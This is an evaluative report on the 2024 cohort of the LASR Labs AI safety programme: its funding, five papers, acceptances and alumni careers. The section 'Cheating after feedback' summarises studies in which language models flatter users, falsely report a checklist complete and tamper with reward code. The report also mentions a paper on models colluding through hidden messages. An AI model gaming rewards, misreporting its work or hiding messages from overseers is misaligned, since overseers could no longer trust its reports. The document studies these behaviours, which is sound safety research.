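# LASR Labs' first cohort, summer 2024: papers, acceptances and placements

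## The programme and the evidence for judging it

London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs is a full-time programme run by Arcadia Impact, a London organisation with several training and career programmes. Small teams, each with an experienced supervisor, spend about three months in London writing a paper on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The first cohort under the LASR name worked from July to September 2024 and produced five papers.

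Funders and applicants judge a programme like this by the quality of its research and by what its participants go on to do. LASR Labs has never published a retrospective or an impact report on any cohort, so the evidence consists of recruitment posts, an interview with a co-director and the papers.

### From AI Safety Hub Labs to LASR Labs

The programme began inside another organisation, AI Safety Hub. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, made two grants totalling $203,959 to start the Hub under its director, Julia Karbing. It made a further grant of £37,359 for the Hub's "Safety Labs", a scheme to match students with mentors for AI safety research.

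By summer 2023 the scheme had become AI Safety Hub Labs. In a public write-up of that round, the organisers named 22 participants in five teams and each team's supervisor (AI Safety Hub, 2023). The work lasted 12 weeks, part-time or full-time, and nobody was paid because the Hub lacked the money. The organisers said they wanted to get people started in safety research and that the quality of the papers had pleasantly surprised them. They were also looking for supervisors and organisers for 2024.

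By the next call for applications, in spring 2024, the programme had its present name, LASR Labs. LASR Labs wrote there that it was "previously run as AI Safety Hub Labs" and gave no reason for the change. Neither that call nor the one of October 2024 mentions Arcadia Impact. The source for the connection is an interview that Joe Hardie, Arcadia's co-director, gave to the community organiser Gergő Gaspar. Hardie said Arcadia grew out of groups at London universities for effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with one's money or career, and later put more weight on AI safety and on experienced professionals. The other co-director, Erin Robertson, works mostly on LASR Labs. Robertson seems to have run the 2024 cohort with Charlie Griffin. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024), one of the cohort's papers, thanks both for their guidance,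 and a participant whom LASR Labs later quoted credited them with finding the supervisors.

In April 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £230,010, about $288,732 at the time, to LASR Labs for its "AI safety fellowship program". It did not state how many cohorts the money was for, so the cost per participant cannot be calculated from the grant. Hardie told Gaspar that Arcadia typically raises money for all its projects together, so its later finances do not show the cost per participant either.

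### The summer 2024 design

Applications closed on 24 April 2024. A technical test and an interview followed, and LASR Labs planned to make offers on 31 May. It asked for strong quantitative skills and some experience of machine learning, but had no other fixed requirements. People applied before the organisers had finished choosing supervisors and projects, which they planned to do by 24 May.

It is hard to tell how selective the programme was, because LASR Labs gave no count of applications for summer 2024. Hardie gave Gaspar a figure of about 500, but for a later round. He said the people who tend to get in include software engineers with years of experience, people who have finished doctorates and a few undergraduates, and that most already understand AI safety fairly well and care about it. That existing interest matters for any claim about careers, because when a programme recruits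 people who already want to enter a field, many of them will enter it.

The programme was to run for 12 weeks, from 1 July to 20 September. In the first week, participants would study and criticise about 12 proposed research projects. LASR Labs presented this as training in "research taste", the ability to tell which projects are worth doing, and said this often takes many years to develop. At the end of the week, participants would rank the projects and the organisers would sort the participants into teams of four. In 2023, every participant had got one of their top-rated projects.

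The teams then had 11 weeks to do the research, write the paper and submit it. They worked in person at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office and research centre that opened in September 2023. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and several other training programmes also had desks there. LASR Labs offered optional reading groups, talks, career coaching, pair programming and sessions on machine-learning skills. Help with keeping to their plans was compulsory. In its call, LASR Labs promised travel expenses and free lunch and dinner on weekdays, but did not mention a stipend.

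LASR Labs listed four similar programmes running that summer and recommended itself to people who liked empirical projects, wanted to work in a team and wanted to publish. Some of the people it accepted could presumably have joined one of the other four instead.

### What counts as success

The call set out two aims. The first was to produce a paper and an accompanying blog post. The second was to advance participants' careers, as the programme was meant for people hoping to join technical AI safety teams within a year. Each aim needs a definition of success before anyone can count how many participants met it.

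LASR Labs said that teams would submit their work "as a preprint, workshop paper, or conference paper". These require very different levels of peer review. Authors post preprints online themselves, without peer review, so any team that finishes writing a paper can have one. Workshops are specialist meetings, usually lasting a day and attached to a larger conference, and their organisers usually accept papers after lighter review than the conference applies. A main-conference paper has passed the conference's full peer review. The leading machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and acceptance to their main programmes carries far more weight than acceptance to one of their workshops.

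The organisers do not always distinguish clearly between workshop papers and main-conference papers. In its call for the winter 2027 round, LASR Labs wrote that recent cohorts had published at "NeurIPS, ICLR, and ICML workshops", where "workshops" may refer to all three conferences or only to ICML. Later in the call, it counted its main-conference papers separately. When one of these posts names a conference, checking for the word "workshop" nearby can help show which kind of paper it means.

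A placement is a job, doctorate or research position that a participant takes up after the programme. Continuing in an existing position does not count. For example, David Chanin, a member of the cohort, already listed University College London as a second affiliation on the team's paper, so staying there would not be a placement.

### How many people took part

LASR Labs planned for teams of four but did not say in its posts how many teams there were. Most of the answer can be worked out from the papers. LASR Labs named five in October 2024, and in four of them the listed affiliations distinguish the participants from the other authors. These four are *Honesty to Subterfuge*, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) and *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed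 of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024).

| Paper | Participants | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | David Chanin, James Wilken-Smith, Tomáš Dulka, Hardik Bhatnagar | Joseph Bloom (Decode Research), Satvik Golechha (independent) |
| McKee-Reid and colleagues | Leo McKee-Reid, Christoph Sträter, Maria Angelica Martinez, Joe Needham | Mikita Balesni (Apollo Research) |
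| Janiak and colleagues | Jett Janiak, Chatrik Singh Mangat, Giorgi Giglemiani, Nora Petrova | Jacek Karwowski (University of Oxford), Stefan Heimersheim (Apollo Research) |
| Giglemiani and colleagues | the same four as in the row above | Stefan Heimersheim (Apollo Research) |

That makes 12 participants in three teams. A fourth team wrote the fifth paper, *Hidden in Plain Text*, about language models that collude through hidden messages. If that team also had four members, as planned, the cohort had 16 people.

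Separating participants from others takes a little judgement. Bloom gave LASR Labs as one of two affiliations but was almost certainly a supervisor, because Bloom is listed last, apart from the four who shared first authorship, and LASR Labs has mentioned supervisors from Decode Research. Karwowski shared equal credit with one of the participants but gave only Oxford as an affiliation and had a separate Open Philanthropy grant. Counting every name in the table would give 17 people for these three teams instead of 12. The method might also miss anyone who dropped out before their team's paper was finished.

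In its call for summer 2025, LASR Labs reported acceptances for "all 5 papers in 2024" and "four out of five groups in 2023". These figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts papers and the second counts groups. One of the four 2024 teams wrote two papers, so the 2024 figure by group is four out of four.

### Who wrote the evidence, and why

Nearly everything in print about the cohort's results comes from calls for applications, which LASR Labs writes to attract good candidates. The spring 2024 call is good evidence of what the organisers intended, but it predates the cohort, and the successes it cites are from the 2023 round. The two rounds' results are easy to confuse because the 2023 figures kept circulating after the 2024 cohort had finished. Robertson (2024) still gave the 2023 acceptance figure when advertising the next round to the Women in Machine Learning mailing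 list on 7 October.

The October 2024 call is the first to contain results from the summer cohort: the titles of the papers, the news that every group had submitted to a workshop or conference, and some feedback scores. Acceptances appear in the call for summer 2025. By 2026, in the calls for summer 2026 and winter 2027, the organisers were giving a single percentage for the careers of alumni from all previous cohorts, so readers cannot work out the 2024 cohort's share.

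The figures may still be accurate. An invented acceptance would be easy to catch, because conferences and workshops publish lists of what they accept. But advertisements are selective, and the organisers have much more reason to mention an alumnus at a well-known laboratory than one who left the field.

The interview has a similar slant. Gaspar publishes a series of conversations with people who build up the AI safety field, and recorded this one in a shared office that Arcadia runs and Gaspar uses. The questions are friendly and mostly about how the programmes work. Hardie said that several of the previous summer's papers had received positive feedback, that workshops and conferences had accepted work from the round, and that other safety papers had cited some of it, but gave no names or numbers.

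Hardie said that Arcadia usually sends Open Philanthropy a report on the past year along with its plans for the next, and typically links to more detailed reports on individual projects. Open Philanthropy therefore very probably has a fuller account of the 2024 cohort. That account may not be neutral, since Hardie advised others writing such reports to concentrate on the biggest wins, though also to be open about their reasoning.

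Other programmes have published such accounts. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, published a retrospective on its summer 2024 round, which ran from June to September. MATS, a larger mentoring programme, did the same for a four-month phase that ended in July 2024 and had some of its 36 scholars in London. It surveyed them at the end and again about five months later, and reported that 75% had published results in some form. In both cases the organisers were writing about their own work, but an outsider can see what they asked and when. AI Safety Hub's write-up of 2023 was much thinner. It summarised projects and didn't follow up on careers, but it did list everyone who took part.

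The papers are by far the strongest evidence. The teams wrote them for other researchers, who can read the methods and try to reproduce the results, and had to state limitations that an advertisement would leave out. But the papers are evidence only about the research. Readers can't tell from a good paper by a team at LISA how much of it the team owed to the programme, to the supervisor or to skills its members already had.

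Claims about this cohort's research are therefore much easier to check than claims about anything else. The papers and the workshops' lists of accepted work are public. Readers can check careers by looking up the people named in the table one at a time, but this is slow and depends on what each person has chosen to make public. LASR Labs is the only source for the feedback scores and the alumni percentage, and it has not published the surveys or records behind them. It has also published no comparison with the applicants it turned down, so there is no evidence to check on whether participants would have reached the same jobs without the programme.

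## Judging the research: the five papers and where they were accepted

Three of the cohort's papers are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. The other two are about how language models behave, one on cheating at tasks and the other on hiding messages. NeurIPS workshops accepted all five in 2024, and two were later accepted at main conferences. The paper on feature absorption, a fault in a popular interpretability tool, has drawn the most follow-up work.

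### Feature absorption

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. On a common view, each concept the model uses corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. There are more concepts than neurons, so the directions overlap, which makes single neurons hard to interpret.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an additional network that researchers train to separate the concepts. Its encoder converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and its decoder uses them to approximate the original activation. A latent "fires" when its value is above zero. Training favours accurate reconstruction but penalises firing, so only a small fraction of latents fire at once. Researchers hope each latent will represent one concept, such as "starts with S" or, more ambitiously, "is being deceptive".

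Chanin and colleagues tested how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present. They used spelling because the right answer is known for every word. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and recorded the activations at the word "dog". For each letter they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, and found the latent that best matched the probe. They did this across Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. No SAE did as well as the probes.

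In the team's main example, latent 6510 of one SAE looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of S-words it catches, is 0.81 out of 1. But it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fires instead. Latent 1085's direction overlaps with the probe's "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as latent 6510's does, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of information about the letter.

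The team then found that switching off latent 1085 affected the model's preference for S over other letters far more than switching off any other latent. When they removed only the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, the effect almost disappeared. The "short" latent had absorbed the more general feature, so anyone relying on latent 6510 to find S-words would miss "short" without knowing it.

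The penalty on firing latents causes absorption. Since "short" always starts with S, the "short" latent can carry some of the "starts with S" direction while the general latent stays off. The SAE then gets the same reconstruction by firing one latent instead of two. The team reproduced this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When the team made one feature occur only alongside another, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the other two. They also proved that absorption lowers the SAE's training loss in this kind of hierarchy.

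To measure absorption in real models, the team looked for words that the probe classified correctly but the letter's own latents missed. They counted such a word as absorbed if a different latent, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had a much larger effect on the model's answer than any other latent. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number the probe classified correctly. The team found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, including some they trained themselves on Llama and Qwen models. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it, and no setting of width or sparsity removed it.

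The team chose the metric's thresholds by inspecting the data. The metric misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent fires only weakly, so it probably underestimates the problem. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another position in the text. All the evidence from real models is about first letters. The team didn't test whether SAEs would miss cases of deception in the same way, though it's plausible.

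### Later work on absorption

*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, includes a version of the metric that also detects partial absorption and absorption shared among several latents. Chanin and Bloom are among the benchmark's authors.

Other researchers tried to prevent absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an SAE with nested groups of latents, in which the smaller groups must reconstruct the activation on their own. On a toy problem modelled on the cohort's, a standard SAE showed absorption and the nested one recovered the true features. But *Feature Hedging* (2025), led by Chanin, showed that the inner groups have too few latents, so they mix features that tend to occur together. Adjusting the weight on each group gave better results on several tests than either the standard SAE or the original nested one.

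*C²R* (2026) used the metric to score a new training method. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) applied the team's criterion to further SAEs and again found more absorption in wider and sparser ones. In very sparse SAEs of one type, however, the latents for a letter fired on only 9–70% of its words, and no other latent had absorbed the rest. A latent that misses words is therefore not proof of absorption, because the SAE may have no proper latent for that letter.

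It is also unclear how well such metrics measure progress. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that many SAE metrics vary about as much between checkpoints of one training run as between different designs, so a small improvement on one of these metrics could easily be noise.

The word "absorption" has since acquired other meanings. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) worked out when an SAE gets a lower loss by representing a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, with a single shared "fruit" direction. Suppose $k$ members of the family are active, each differs from the shared direction by $\alpha$, and each latent that fires adds $\lambda$ to the loss. Representing the members separately gives a loss of $\lambda k$. Using only the shared direction gives $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$, which is lower once $\lambda$ exceeds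 $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$. This is almost the reverse of the "short" example, where the specific latent takes over from the general one. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three meanings of absorption and warn that claims about one are hard to reconcile with claims about another. Their formula therefore doesn't predict the absorption rate that the LASR team measured.

### Cheating after feedback

A model engages in specification gaming, or reward hacking, when it earns a high score without doing what the task's designer wanted. In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious cheating, and found that some then edited the code that calculated their own reward. They thought this behaviour might be too complex for a model to discover by exploration. McKee-Reid and colleagues tested whether models could discover it from feedback alone.

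They adapted the same five tasks. In the mildest, the model could score well by agreeing with a user's philosophical views. In the next, it had to overrate bad poetry. In two more, it could falsely report that a checklist for an expensive experiment was complete. In the last, it could tamper with its reward code.

After each attempt, the team showed the model its reward. If the reward was too low, they told the model to reflect on how to improve and try again, with its earlier attempts and reflections still in its context. This all happened in one conversation, without changing the model's weights. The team called the method in-context reinforcement learning.

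On the harder checklist task, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini never cheated in 10,000 single attempts, but it cheated in 2% of conversations with feedback. The larger gpt-4o cheated in 0.2% of single attempts. With feedback, the rates for gpt-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview rose from just above zero to as high as 97%, and more capable models tended to find the cheat sooner and more often. The team ran 512 conversations with gpt-4o-mini, 128 with gpt-4o and only 32 with each of the o1 models. They also tried the reward-tampering task with gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini, and neither model ever succeeded with feedback alone.

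The team also trained gpt-4o-mini on its own successful cheats, one task after another. In three runs the examples came from conversations with feedback, and in three from single attempts. The trained model tampered with its reward in two of the feedback runs, though very rarely, and in none of the others. This comparison is weak because the team ended a run whenever a task yielded fewer than ten examples. Two of the single-attempt runs ended after the second task, so only the one that finished supports the finding that single-attempt training led to no tampering. In one workshop listing, McKee-Reid and colleagues wrote in their abstract that feedback "increases" the model's tendency to cheat, but in the full paper they wrote that it "may increase" it.

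The bigger limitation is that cheating was the only way to get a high reward. The 97% measures how readily a model finds a cheat after repeated low scores for honest work, not how often it would cheat in normal use or in training that mostly rewards honest work. Some cases were also not clearly deceptive, because the model tried to finish the items on the checklist even though the prompt said it was too late. All the models were OpenAI's, and the team trained only the smallest.

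The near-zero rates for single attempts are also out of date. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models with no task-specific training systematically earned high visible rewards while doing badly on hidden safety goals. Its tests differed from those used in 2024, so the results can't be compared directly, but cheating no longer seems to depend on repeated feedback.

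### Stable regions and synthetic activations

One team wrote the other two interpretability papers. In their posts announcing the papers, Janiak and colleagues and Giglemiani and colleagues both name Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research as the team's supervisor. Both papers build on an experiment that Heimersheim and Jake Mendel published in July 2024. The two researchers found that small changes to an activation in GPT-2, an early language model, barely affected its output, but that the output changed abruptly once the changes passed a certain size. They called the range where the output barely changed an activation plateau.

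Janiak and colleagues looked for this pattern in newer models and asked what the regions correspond to. They recorded the activations $A$ and $B$ that two prompts produced after the first layer, then replaced $A$ with the blend $A + \alpha(B - A)$. They measured how far the model's final activations moved at each of 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very", the output barely changed at first, then jumped and settled again. For two similar prompts, ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed steadily. The team concluded that similar prompts probably share a region and dissimilar ones don't.

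The team then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training, and absent in untrained models. This result is better supported than the link between regions and meaning, which rests largely on six hand-written pairs, backed by a wider analysis in an appendix. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. The team noted that Gemma models were an exception to the general pattern.

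Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether a sum of SAE latents behaves like a real activation. In the smallest version of GPT-2, they pushed 1,000 real activations step by step towards various targets and recorded the step at which the output changed fastest. That step averaged 41 when the targets were other real activations and 52 when they were random points. It averaged 50 for synthetic targets with latents matched only for how often they fire, and 43 when the angles between latents were matched as well. On a statistic for the difference between two distributions, where 0 means identical, the random points scored 0.45 against the real activations, the simpler synthetic targets 0.28 and the angle-matched ones 0.11.

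So a random collection of latents is a poor imitation of a real activation, and the relationships between the latents matter. But even the careful version had weaker plateaus than real activations. Part of its advantage over the simpler version came from its targets being closer to the starting points, and the gap between the two versions shrank when the team allowed for this.

Research on plateaus has continued with *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), which rotates activations while keeping their length fixed, to separate the effect of direction from that of size. For the basic phenomenon, the paper cites Heimersheim's work with Mendel and a 2025 study that Heimersheim co-wrote. Because Heimersheim, the supervisor, worked on plateaus both before and after the cohort, it is hard to tell how much the cohort's two papers added.

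### Checking the five acceptances

*Hidden in Plain Text*, by Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, studies how language models might collude through hidden messages and how to prevent it. Their announcement lists four participants and two supervisors, which is consistent with a cohort of 16 people in four teams.

Public listings confirm the claim by LASR Labs that NeurIPS workshops accepted all five papers.

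| Paper | NeurIPS 2024 workshop | Main conference |
|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | Interpretable AI | NeurIPS 2025 (oral) |
| McKee-Reid and colleagues | Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR); Safe Generative AI | none known |
| Janiak and colleagues | Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning (SciForDL) | none known |
| Giglemiani and colleagues | Attributing Model Behavior at Scale (ATTRIB) | none known |
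| Mathew and colleagues | Safe Generative AI | IJCNLP-AACL 2025 |

IJCNLP-AACL is a conference on language processing, held in Mumbai in December 2025, and Mathew and colleagues have a paper in its main proceedings.

The 2023 result, four groups out of five, is harder to interpret because it combines NeurIPS workshops with ICLR, a main conference, and LASR Labs didn't say how many groups reached each. The rise from four in five to five in five therefore doesn't show that the research improved. If any 2023 group had a paper in ICLR's main programme, that paper had passed a more selective review than any of the 2024 papers had by the end of 2024.

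A workshop acceptance shows that a team finished a paper and that reviewers outside the programme thought it worth discussing, but not that the results are secure. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) twice called their experiments preliminary in *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper*, an earlier version of the stable-regions paper listed at the same workshop. Counting acceptances instead of papers would also overstate the cohort's output, since one paper can appear at several workshops. Most importantly, workshop acceptance didn't distinguish the absorption paper from the other four, although their later histories were very different.

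The apparently lower acceptance rate for the MATS extension that ended in July 2024 is not directly comparable with LASR Labs' rate, because MATS counted people and LASR Labs counted papers. A MATS scholar who publishes nothing lowers the MATS figure, while a LASR participant who contributes little still has a team's paper to show. MATS reported that 75% of its scholars had published in some form, "of which 57% got accepted to a conference". That would mean about 43% of all scholars had a paper accepted, but the same retrospective later gives 57% as the share of the whole cohort with a peer-reviewed paper. Counted by person, all 16 LASR participants had a workshop paper and eight eventually had a main-conference paper, though the main-conference acceptances took more than a year. MATS followed up after about five months and heard from only 18 of 36 scholars.

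### The NeurIPS 2025 oral

NeurIPS 2025 selected "A is for Absorption", by the summer 2024 cohort, for an oral, a talk given to a small minority of accepted papers. The programme lists it in the *Oral 4A Language Model 2* session on 4 December 2025. In its call for summer 2026, LASR Labs wrote that NeurIPS had accepted half of the spring 2025 cohort's papers "and even an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2025", so a reader would naturally credit that cohort with the oral. LASR Labs later counted three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025, including the oral, without saying which cohorts wrote them.

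The paper had changed a good deal since the programme ended. The workshop abstract describes the spelling experiments but no toy models or proof. In October 2024 a follow-up post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, explained that the original work had only hypothesised the cause, and set out to demonstrate it with artificial features. The conference version of the paper included such a demonstration and listed a sixth author, Satvik Golechha. The team had found and named absorption during its three months in London, but some of the work that made the case convincing came afterwards. The team also had unusual expertise, since Chanin and Bloom had both helped write SAELens, the software it used to train its toy SAEs.

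## Judging the placements: where participants went and what the programme can claim

LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. That figure covers several cohorts, and LASR Labs has never given one for summer 2024 alone. Public pages show that at least two of the cohort's 16 or so members work in the field now. No published evidence shows how many would have entered the field without the programme.

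### What the organisers have said

LASR Labs has described its alumni's careers in five calls for applications.

| Call | Alumni covered | Employers named | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 2023 cohort | UK AI Safety Institute, OpenAI | three people at the Institute, one at OpenAI |
| October 2024 | "previous cohorts" | the same two, Leap Labs, def/acc | none |
| Spring 2025 | "previous cohorts" | the first two, Apollo Research, Open Philanthropy | none |
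| Early 2026 | "previous cohorts" | the same four as in spring 2025 | 90% of alumni |
| Later in 2026 | "previous cohorts" | the same four, Geodesic Research, the EU AI Act office | 90% of alumni |

LASR Labs gave numbers for particular employers only in the first call, and those numbers were for the 2023 round. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, has since been renamed the AI Security Institute. The alumnus at OpenAI worked on testing for dangerous capabilities.

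LASR Labs published its October 2024 call within weeks of the end of the summer programme and added two names to the list: Leap Labs, which had desks at LISA, and def/acc, short for "defensive acceleration". Either could have hired someone from the summer cohort or a 2023 participant who had changed jobs. LASR Labs also mentioned alumni doing independent research, which can mean anything from a funded project to unpaid work between jobs.

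The spring 2025 call is the most informative about this cohort because the next cohort was still at work, so every alumnus came from summer 2024 or earlier. LASR Labs now listed Apollo Research and Open Philanthropy among its alumni's employers. Apollo researchers had co-written three of the cohort's five papers, so it's quite plausible that someone from the cohort went there, but LASR Labs named nobody. Leap Labs and def/acc were no longer listed, which suggests that LASR Labs was choosing which employers to mention.

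LASR Labs first gave a percentage in early 2026 and repeated it in the call for winter 2027, although another cohort had probably finished in between. The share may have stayed the same, or nobody may have recalculated it.

The 90% figure pools all the cohorts, so it is weak evidence about summer 2024. The 2023 round had 22 participants, the summer 2024 round about 16, and the two rounds of 2025 perhaps 12 to 16 each. That makes about 65 alumni by early 2026, of whom six or seven would be outside the field. Between nine and 16 of the summer 2024 participants could therefore be in the field, depending on how many of those six or seven came from that cohort, though neither extreme is likely.

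The 90% may include people who "have gone on to work" in the field but have since left it. LASR Labs doesn't say whether it also includes doctoral students, people on short contracts or people who already worked in the field when they applied. The category is also broader than the programme's stated aim of helping people join technical safety teams. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, makes grants, and the EU AI Act office deals with regulation. A job at either may be an excellent outcome, but it doesn't show that the programme produced a technical researcher.

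### What participants' own pages show

A web search for five of the 12 participants named in the first three teams' papers finds two who now work on AI safety. MATS lists Giorgi Giglemiani as a research engineer at the UK AI Security Institute. Hardik Bhatnagar's website describes work on AI safety, with a focus on evaluating language models and understanding how they fail, and mentions the LASR project on feature absorption.

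The count of two is a minimum because the search didn't establish current jobs for the other three, who may still be in the field. Calculating a share would require the same check for the remaining seven and for the four who wrote the paper on hidden messages.

Even a complete list would need careful reading, because a simple count of alumni in AI safety would include David Chanin as a success without showing what the programme contributed. ML Anthology's *Chanin, David*, an index of machine learning publications, lists two main-conference papers on sparse autoencoders from 2025, so Chanin stayed in the field for some time. But it also lists a different paper at the main NeurIPS conference in 2024. Submissions for that conference closed in May, before the programme began, so Chanin was already publishing at that level without LASR Labs.

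### Why the denominator matters

Suppose a programme surveys its 15 alumni, ten reply, and nine of those work in AI safety. The programme can truthfully report that 90% of respondents work in the field. The share of all alumni who do could be anywhere from 60% (9 of 15), if none of the five who didn't reply work in it, to 93% (14 of 15), if all five do.

These numbers are invented, but low response rates are common. MATS got replies from 46% of alumni in one survey. People who have left the field also have less reason to answer a survey about it, so the true share is probably lower than the reported one.

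LASR Labs may not have this problem, because its cohorts are small enough for the organisers to know without a survey where nearly everyone went. If they counted every alumnus, the 90% figure could be exactly right. They could settle this by publishing the number of alumni, the number they traced and the date of the count.

ARENA, a course that teaches machine learning engineering for AI safety, published much more about a round that overlapped with the LASR cohort. ARENA 4.0 ran at LISA from 2 September to 4 October 2024. According to its impact report, ARENA chose 33 participants from about 350 applicants and surveyed them on the first and last days. Four had secured full-time safety jobs by the end, and 24 more were applying for such jobs or planning to. Their average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.7 to 8.2 out of 10, but two participants became less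 confident.

ARENA's success rate also depends heavily on how success is defined. It was 12% (4 of 33) if only people with jobs are counted. Including those who were applying or planning to apply would raise it to 85%, much closer to LASR's 90%. Neither figure shows which programme is better, because ARENA counted on the last day of a five-week course and LASR Labs counted up to three years after its participants had finished.

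One commenter on the report asked what the course had cost, and another pointed to a public grant of £245,895. If all of that went on this round, it comes to about £7,450 per participant. The second commenter also asked how four people could have completed entire hiring processes in so short a time, and what would have happened to them without the course. The question about timing matters because some of them may have applied before the course began, but the report doesn't address it.

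### Would they have got there anyway?

A programme's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. A placement adds a researcher to the field only if the participant would not have found similar work without the programme and the employer would not have found someone equally good. Otherwise, the programme may have changed who does the job but not how much work gets done.

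The first condition may not hold for this cohort. By Hardie's account, LASR Labs tends to admit people who already care about AI safety, and its call for summer 2024 didn't mention a stipend. In a MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People willing to spend three months on safety research without a promise of pay are likely to keep looking for a way into the field if one programme rejects them. One member of the cohort, whom LASR Labs quoted in October 2024, had already begun changing careers and described the programme as coming "during the early stages of my career transition into AI safety".

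The programme could still be the reason participants got their placements. They worked beside potential employers at LISA and finished with a paper to show them. The programme may also have kept some of them from giving up early in a career change. Better evidence would require knowing what happened to similar people who didn't take part.

In 2026 an evaluation specialist with no stake in the field's programmes audited 17 of them, including LASR Labs, MATS and ARENA. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their career claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. None had specified its measures of success before a cohort began. The programmes that discussed counterfactual impact relied on asking participants, who cannot observe what they would have done otherwise and may feel grateful to the programme.

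The audit covered only published evidence. A MATS staff member replied that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but had shared none of them publicly. It isn't clear whether any of them had a comparison group.

### Comparing participants with near misses

The auditor proposed comparing people who narrowly got into a programme with people who narrowly missed out. Most programmes receive far more applications than they can accept, and score them. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be very similar, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the programme. The method is called regression discontinuity. If $s$ is an applicant's score, $c$ is the cutoff and $Y$ is 1 for someone who later works in AI safety and 0 for someone who doesn't, the estimated effect is

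$$\tau = \lim_{s \downarrow c} E[Y \mid s] - \lim_{s \uparrow c} E[Y \mid s].$$

This is the gap, at the cutoff, between the share of accepted applicants in the field and the share of rejected ones.

The method works only if small differences in score mean little, and some evidence suggests that they do. When a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior AI safety researchers, their average rating changed by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, but the changes in individual ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.37. One of the two strongest performers had initially seemed below average.

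The auditor suggested checking whether each applicant was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Researchers could find most of this on public pages, without a survey. For the summer 2024 round, the 18 months ended in November 2025, so the comparison is already possible. Applicants supplied their data for a different purpose, so using it for this comparison would require their consent or another legal basis.

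A randomised trial would give stronger evidence. A programme could choose its last few participants by lottery from equally promising applicants. The MATS staff member objected that mentors volunteer their time and choose their own scholars, so MATS can't impose anyone on them. This objection seems weaker for LASR Labs, where the organisers recruit the participants and sort them into teams. The other objection, that losing even slightly better people matters when time is short, applies to both programmes, but not to a study of past applicants.

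### What a count of placements would miss

Several people who replied to the audit argued that programmes do more than get participants jobs they would never otherwise have had.

One benefit of a programme can be that people start safety work sooner. The MATS staff member said MATS's main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, a researcher who starts a year early may do much of their useful work in that year. A comparison at 18 months would not show the benefit of someone starting after three months instead of fifteen. This is a serious flaw in the proposed measure, but recording when each person got their first job in the field would easily fix it. In MATS's own survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months.

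Programmes also screen candidates for employers. An employer with 300 applicants can learn something from LASR Labs having chosen one of them, and more from reading that person's paper. This saves the employer time even if it would eventually have hired someone just as good. The auditor agreed and suggested asking hiring managers what the search would otherwise have cost. Screening also complicates the comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If two applicants are equally able and an employer picks the one with LASR Labs on their CV, the study will record a benefit from the programme, although the field has gained only a quicker search.

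The hardest objection to answer is that a few people may account for most of a programme's impact. Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, said the best three participants out of 15 often seem to matter more than the other 12 combined. A study of people near the cutoff would never include those three. The founder of Apollo Research has said the organisation would not exist without MATS. If that is true, this one case could outweigh dozens of ordinary placements.

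The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. The LASR cohort offers some support for both sides. One of its five papers has drawn most of the follow-up work, which fits the ML4Good argument, but that paper's team included Chanin, who was already publishing at NeurIPS. Without the programme, though, Chanin might not have worked on absorption, or with those three colleagues. A study that recorded only whether people had jobs in AI safety would not show whether the programme had this effect.

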